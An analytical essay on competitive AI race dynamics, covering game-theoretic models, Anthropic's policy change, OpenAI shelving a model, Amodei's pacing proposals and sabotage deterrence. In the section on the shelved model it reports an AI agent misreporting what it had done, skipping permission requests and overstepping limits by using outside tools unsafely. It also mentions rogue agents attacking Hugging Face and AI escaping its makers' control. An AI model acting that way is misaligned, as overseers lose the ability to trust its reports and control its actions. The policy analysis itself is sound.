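Testing an AI system, monitoring its behavior and fixing problems takes time, and a developer who fears a rival may choose not to take that time. Most formal models of the AI race start from this trade-off between speed and safety. The trade-off might be less severe than it looks because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, faster AI progress could also speed up alignment research. But developers still need time to apply that research, and a race gives them less time to do so.

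### Trading safety for speed

Later papers often start from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published at the Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four quantities decide what happens:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- Capability is a team's skill at building AI, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
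- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own level.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

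Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, *µ* is 1, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. If both teams set safety at 0.5, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its own level. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by one point. Because a win brings success only half the time, this would raise its chance of success by half a point. But the cut would also make a win one point riskier, and the team wins half the time, so its chance of success would fall by the same half point. In general, the equilibrium level of safety is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

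With *µ* still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind does the same.

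Adding teams can make disaster less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If *µ* is 6 and enmity is a half, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods that offer little advantage to teams that skimp on safety, and reducing enmity between teams by sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also warn that secrecy about capability would make trust harder to build. Their result about information isn't evidence against safety inspections, because teams in the model can't observe one another's precautions or make agreements. The model also assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster,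 so its percentages aren't forecasts and are more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

### When restraint is stable

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) illustrates this with two countries that could build nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that gets them first can take 2 from the other. Both countries get 0 if neither builds, and each loses 1 if both do. But a country that builds gets 1 instead of 0 if the other abstains, and loses 1 instead of 2 if the other builds, so both build.

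Whether AI fits this pattern depends on how dangerous haste is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for risks such as war, misuse and loss of control.

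A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 per cent. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, the country comes out 6 ahead and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 25, it ends up 9 worse off, so when both countries are holding back, neither has a reason to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game.

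Mutual acceleration is stable in the coordination game too. Once its rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whatever it does, and it can still gain 16 by accelerating. A large shared loss makes restraint possible, but each country also has to expect the other to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest in AI over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until it arrives, both countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI. Suppose that *c* is 10, which leaves a temptation of 6, and that each country fixes its pace at the start. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI comes closer. It may be hard even at the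 beginning, because a faster developer can win customers now. For careful development to earn more before AGI arrives, something would have to offset that advantage, such as customers abandoning unreliable products.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, reaches a bleaker result. He models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is aligned and brings a prize worth *V*, of which the follower may get a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. Leaving out the follower's share for now, the payoffs are:

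- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose the prize is 30, the investment costs 10, and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned. If each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, the leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −20. A player therefore expects to lose by deploying, but to lose 14 more by letting the rival deploy. If each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs are −186 and −200, and the difference is still 14. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them.

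In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. But deployment is worth the risk only once the prize reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because rational players in it deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, for example, the upper threshold rises to 262.5.

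In nuclear deterrence, a country that decides not to launch a first strike avoids the war it would have started. The more destructive that war would be, the more reason the country has to hold back. In Tan's AI race, a player that holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway, because its rival deploys.

He concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race if it only convinces players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But it could also convince them that alignment is less likely to work, which does change the result in his equations. If the players lowered their estimate of *π* from 80 to 40 per cent, the prize would have to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before they preferred to lead. The warning would then have some effect, though it would do little to slow a race for an enormous prize.

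Fear of a catastrophe could also speed the race up. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 per cent. It then has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium is the 20-point gap multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, so it is 20 if the harm is 100 and 200 if the harm is 1,000. Two rivals can both believe they are the more careful, although at most one of them can be right. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan gives Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman as examples.

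### One game that fits both results

Abraham and colleagues find that a big enough danger can make restraint stable, while Tan finds that the size of the danger makes no difference. The same game can produce both results. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues' RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his own describes players who are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate.

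Suppose that two builders compete for a prize of 100, and that losing to a safe rival is worth 0. A disaster costs both of them *D*. Fast building has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and careful building a 5 per cent chance. A fast builder always beats a careful one, and two builders at the same pace each have an even chance of winning. One builder's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival builds carefully | Rival builds fast |
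|---|---|---|
| Build carefully | 47.5 − 0.05*D* | −0.2*D* |
| Build fast | 80 − 0.2*D* | 40 − 0.2*D* |

For example, two careful builders each have a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if they do, which gives each an expected gain of 47.5. There is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose *D*.

If the rival builds fast, building fast is better by 40 whatever *D* is, which is Tan's result. The risk is 20 per cent either way, because the fast rival would beat a careful builder and create the same risk. If the rival is careful, building fast adds 32.5 to the expected prize and 15 percentage points to the risk, so building carefully is better once *D* is more than about 217. The best choice is then to do what the rival does, which makes this the coordination game that Abraham and colleagues describe.

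If *D* is 500, two careful builders can each expect to gain 22.5, while two fast ones can each expect to lose 60. Two builders may still both build fast, because one who is careful against a fast rival can expect to lose 100. So when *D* is above 217, the choice to build fast depends more on fear of the rival than on the size of the disaster.

The size still matters if a builder isn't sure what its rival will do. For careful building to be the better choice, the chance that the rival is careful has to be more than 40/(0.15*D* + 7.5):

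| Cost of a disaster | Chance of a careful rival that makes careful building better |
|---|---|
| 100 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 300 | 76% |
| 500 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 5% |

A warning shot that raised both builders' estimate of *D* from 300 to 1,000 could therefore stop a race if each thought the other was as likely to be careful as to build fast. It would not stop the race if each was certain that the other would build fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its rival does. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to run such a race.

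Tan's result also depends on the careful builder having no chance against a fast one. If the careful builder had a 20 per cent chance of winning, careful building would be better even against a fast rival once *D* passed 700, because each win by the careful builder would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Fast builders might well lose sometimes, for instance if an accident forced them to start again. Abraham and colleagues similarly mention that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash and make the faster country lose its advantage.

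### Penalties and shared prizes

Tan's remedies change the payoffs so that building carefully makes sense even when a rival is moving fast. One is private liability, which falls only on the developer who deploys an unsafe system. A court can't collect damages after everyone has died, so Tan wants developers to deposit money beforehand. They would lose the deposit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed.

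In the game above, a penalty of more than 40 for building fast would make building carefully the better choice whatever the rival did. Tan's model requires a much larger deposit, twice *D*, to make the leader take both players' losses from a disaster into account. No company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin, as he acknowledges, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some premature deployments. His formula may also overstate the amount needed. He assumes in it that the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but under his proposal anyone who deploys without a certificate would lose it. With a *D* of 100 and an 80 per cent chance of alignment, the formula gives a deposit of 200, but 40 would be enough if the leader was certain to lose it.

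The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty that gives the loser part of the benefits of successful AGI. If the loser in the game above received 30 per cent, the advantage of building fast against a fast rival would fall from 40 to 16, and at 50 per cent it would disappear. In Tan's own model, with his earlier figures and a loss of 100 from catastrophe, a 40 per cent share is enough to remove the suicide region.

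A windfall clause is most needed if AGI gives the winner decisive power, but then nobody could make the winner hand over the loser's share. A rival who expects the winner to break the treaty therefore still has reason to hurry. Penalties are also hard to enforce between countries. A government can take a company's deposit, but no authority could force the United States or China to forfeit one. Both remedies would therefore be easier to apply to companies under one government than to rival states.

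### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that, if they hold, racing is dangerous in three ways.

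The first is war, because a country that expects to be left defenceless has a strong reason to attack its rival's project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of this:

- The rival doesn't realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it.
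- The project stays secret. That is unlikely, because it would need so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- The rival thinks it can win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Espionage makes this worse for the leader. A rival keeps up if its spies can steal the leader's work, and has more reason to attack if they can't.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army would be an extreme threat to its makers if it escaped, and the rapid progress needed to build one would leave them little time to prevent an escape.

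The third risk is a domestic coup, which Amodei also fears. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes a coup more likely, because the project would be hurried and secret, and the public would have no chance to examine it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that two informed governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper by Moral Weights, a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions,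 but whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

The Manhattan Trap is a good reply to anyone who assumes that winning the race is safe, but the dangers of winning can be serious without being worse than defeat. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Adding two invented figures, an 8 per cent chance that racing starts a war and a 5 per cent chance that the winners seize power at home, raises the total risk of racing to about 21 per cent, which makes abstaining slightly better. But if the United States were certain that China would go ahead, it would still build. Like the worked game, the argument depends on the rival being willing to stop.

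### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has withdrawn an important safety promise, partly because of its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral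 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly powerful model has contained the risk, it will match their protections and delay if necessary. It makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

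This is close to the best strategy in the worked game when a disaster would be very harmful, which is to be careful if the rival is careful but not if the rival is fast. Katzke and Futerman recommend conditional promises for this reason. But such a promise reassures rivals only if they can tell when it applies, and Anthropic judges the conditions itself and expects that it often won't have enough information. The condition about competitors is also fragile, because if five companies made the same promise and one of them was careless, the other four would no longer have to delay.

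Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation as reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that some protections it had planned might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

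These problems would exist without rivals, but a company without rivals could wait until it had solved them. Competition therefore probably affected how Anthropic responded to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong. He reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's promises.

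The same policy is also evidence that competition can improve safety. Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and within months of the policy's first version OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The models above leave out this kind of imitation because they treat precautions only as a disadvantage. If customers, employees and governments reward a company for being careful, its rivals have a reason to copy it.

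### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

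The signatories would agree on little else. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. They signed alongside Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Some signatories run or have founded AI companies, so they may have commercial reasons to criticise a competitor.

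The accusation about pledges is partly right. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it didn't do so "quietly", since it announced the February change publicly and explained it at length. The charge that it warns about a technology while racing to build it is accurate. It may be racing because it sincerely believes that its rivals are more dangerous, which would be Tan's saviour premium, or because it wants the money and influence that come with leading. Both motives would produce the same behaviour, and the same people can have both.

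### The model OpenAI didn't release

The best recent evidence that a company in a race can still hold back is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it was better than earlier models at completing hard tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a more capable product. Kanchwala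 (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, also reports these problems.

This decision disproves the strongest claim about racing, that competition forces companies to release whatever they have. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it. OpenAI also made the decision after a summer of incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

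OpenAI also didn't stop developing AI. It planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Withholding a product protects the public from that product, but it doesn't prevent an accident inside the company or slow the research that leads to superintelligence.

### Finding the cause

Tan considers OpenAI's earlier behaviour evidence that racing erodes safety. In May 2024 the company closed its Superalignment team after both the team's leaders resigned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that, according to press reports, OpenAI never gave the team the 20 per cent of its computing power it had promised. But a company can neglect a team because of competition, internal quarrels or doubts about the research, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

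The cases from 2026 have the same limitation. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in February without competitors, or what OpenAI would have done in September if a rival had been about to launch a much better model. Companies' explanations are useful evidence, but companies have reasons to choose flattering ones. A company that wanted the revenue may say its rivals forced it to act, and one whose product didn't work well enough may say it put safety first. Outsiders also hear about models that companies shelve, but not about those that barely passed because the launch date was close.

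Researchers could learn more by comparing many decisions, but they would need to know how long each company tested each model, how many exceptions it made to its own rules, and how far ahead or behind it believed it was. If companies regularly shortened their tests after a rival's launch and lengthened them when they were ahead, competition would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic has made one such comparison easier by promising to delay if it has a significant lead and can't show that the risk is contained. If it gains such a lead and carries on without showing this, competition was probably not the main thing stopping it from pausing.

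## Can rivals slow down together?

A company that says it is rushing because of its competitors ought to welcome an agreement that slows them all down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing AI companies, said that the industry should slow down. An American law could bind all three, but no authority can bind both the United States and China, so the two governments would have to make a deal and find ways to verify each other's compliance. How hard that would be depends partly on whether China is already racing.

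### Is China racing?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and largely agree. They don't yet see the secrecy and tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

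The US hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the US government were sure that the next few years would decide everything, it would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up.

Public silence is weak evidence that a government has no secret programme, since a government hiding one would be silent too. China's scattered computing power, mentioned earlier, is better evidence, because a crash programme would be hard to hide.

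The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies that aim to build AGI. They include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a route to superintelligence in September 2025. A government may not need its own AGI programme if its country's companies are already competing to build AGI.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published on 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run fast on its chips, and expects AI to do this as well as he does within six months or a year. He carries on because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also says that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic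 bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported the post.

Liu's reasoning is close to Amodei's, with the sides reversed. One blog post shows that people in China can find the argument for racing as persuasive as people in California do, though it can't show what Beijing intends. Zhang adds that Chinese technologists thought until recently that they shared their American colleagues' aims, and are furious to discover that some Americans see a new Cold War.

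China might also be holding back only because it has to. In a paper on how the contest might look in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI. If Beijing has no crash programme because it is short of chips, it could start one when Chinese factories catch up. Either way, a deal would be easier now than after such a programme had started, because governments find it easier to promise not to begin something than to close it down.

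### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that had 172 million views, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post. Four days later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

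Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He doesn't want companies to stop training models.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. The agents did little damage, but he thinks a more capable group with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that in six to twelve months such a group might take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

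Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He sides with Christiano on how much people can learn from weaker systems. If Yudkowsky is right that the most important lessons won't carry over to stronger systems, an extra year would help much less.

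The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, the sort of access its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
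2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They need their governments' help with some of this, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

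### How much time a lead can buy

According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei argues in his essay that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, run the alignment risks that American companies are avoiding, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

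Under this rule, the leader can delay the technology by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose that American laboratories are eight months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed. The gap closes after 16 months, by which time the Americans have done eight months' work instead of 16, a delay of eight months. If they slow only to three-quarters speed, the gap lasts 32 months, but the delay is still eight. Amodei wants a year or two, and the best Chinese open models are only some months behind, so American companies probably can't get the time he wants by themselves.

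His answer is to extend the American lead. Besides the chip controls he proposed in January, he wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies and tighter security at American laboratories. If these measures held Chinese laboratories to 60 per cent of the Americans' full speed, the Americans could also slow to 60 per cent and keep their lead indefinitely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks, and speeding up work on technology for verifying agreements.

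*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also convince Beijing that it needs its own chips and AGI as soon as possible.

A long American lead could also provoke the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman fear. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the US gained a lasting advantage.

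Bauschard also asks what counts as a lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories and hospitals, and this month's best model may be second next month. This is a problem for Amodei's rule in particular, because a company can't slow down by the length of its lead without knowing how long the lead is. If it underestimates the lead, it does less safety work than it could have, and if it overestimates the lead, it falls behind.

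Shultz objects to the contrast between careful Americans and reckless Chinese. He says Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese researchers are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies plainly aren't preventing misalignment, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of "concerning" behaviour by its models. He is right that the contrast needs evidence, but Amodei's rule doesn't entirely depend on it. Amodei would still fear what an authoritarian government might do with an AI that obeyed it perfectly.

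### What the rivals and the president said

Altman replied within hours, agreeing with Amodei about pacing and calling embedded evaluators "a great idea" that OpenAI would adopt too. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Musk also agreed with Amodei. Shultz credits the essay with starting a conversation that included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But Altman's only definite promise was to adopt embedded evaluators, and a company can do that without slowing down.

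President Trump's rejection of an AI slowdown mattered more than this agreement, because American companies need the government's support to coordinate legally and only a government can negotiate with China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his decision on 14 September.

The sharpest criticism of the evaluators is that they lack power. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run. Publicity still has some effect, as METR's severe review of Anthropic's risk report showed, but a company can decide to put up with it.

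In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry can regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Amodei, who proposed some laws in November, could reply that this is why he wants them.

### From a plan to a law

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei reports that outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and that the company has taken other first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. He also says that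 a *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* has recommended similar steps to the whole industry. If so, the Trump administration now supports using evaluators, which is the part of the plan that does least to slow companies down.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the law to set a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills before Congress as a way to restrain China.

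Mowshowitz backs these proposals but complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". This disagreement affects how much slowing is enough. A speed limit helps if careful engineering can make superintelligence safe, because it gives engineers time to be careful. But if nobody knows how to make it safe, as MIRI believes, a speed limit only postpones the disaster.

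Amodei also admits that his strategy has conflicting effects. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This method works best for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the field.

Part 2 calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. He still opposes a pause by the United States alone. His conditional support is compatible with Part 2 if he thinks nobody can meet the condition, and people who want a halt have good reason to press him on what would meet it.

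Pacing also has no agreed definition. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing how fast AI develops, speeding up when institutions can cope and slowing down when they can't. He expects governments to try it eventually, and fears they will adopt a flawed version unless somebody first works out what to limit and how to enforce it. For example, capping models' test scores gives companies a reason to make them score badly.

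### Has anything slowed down?

Very little has visibly slowed since September, apart from OpenAI's short delay over GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, which the testing company Artificial Analysis reported under the headline *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence* (2026).

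Releases are a poor measure of how fast research is moving, however, because a company might do research as fast as ever and delay the results, or slow its research and still release models that it had nearly finished. Amodei also warned in the first essay that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether pacing is working, but they could judge better if companies published how much computation they use to improve capabilities and how long each new generation of models takes to develop.

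### Holding rivals back with threats

If the United States and China can't trust each other enough for a deal, fear of sabotage might restrain them instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this proposal, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres.

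Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless, since the two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the strategy, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), on this point. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratory.

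David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), looks for changes that would let the threat meet the conditions for deterrence. One general condition is that a government must know which action will bring an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence uses the same buildings and chips as an ordinary AI business. Suppose that one large project in twenty is a real bid, and that a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of real bids but also raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the ordinary projects. Only about a third of its alarms would then be correct. A state that attacked every time would mostly be bombing office software. (The figures are invented.)

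The damage also has to last. If a project is six months from success and an attack sets it back by three, the attacker has gained three months and started a conflict. Repeating the attack every six months could make the project take twelve months instead of six. A copy of the model in another country would shorten the delay.

The threat of attack might make matters worse, because a government that expected one would scatter its computers, bury them or hide them among civilian ones. Its rivals would then know less about its work, which would lead to more false alarms and make it harder for inspectors to verify any later agreement between the two countries.

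### What inspectors could check

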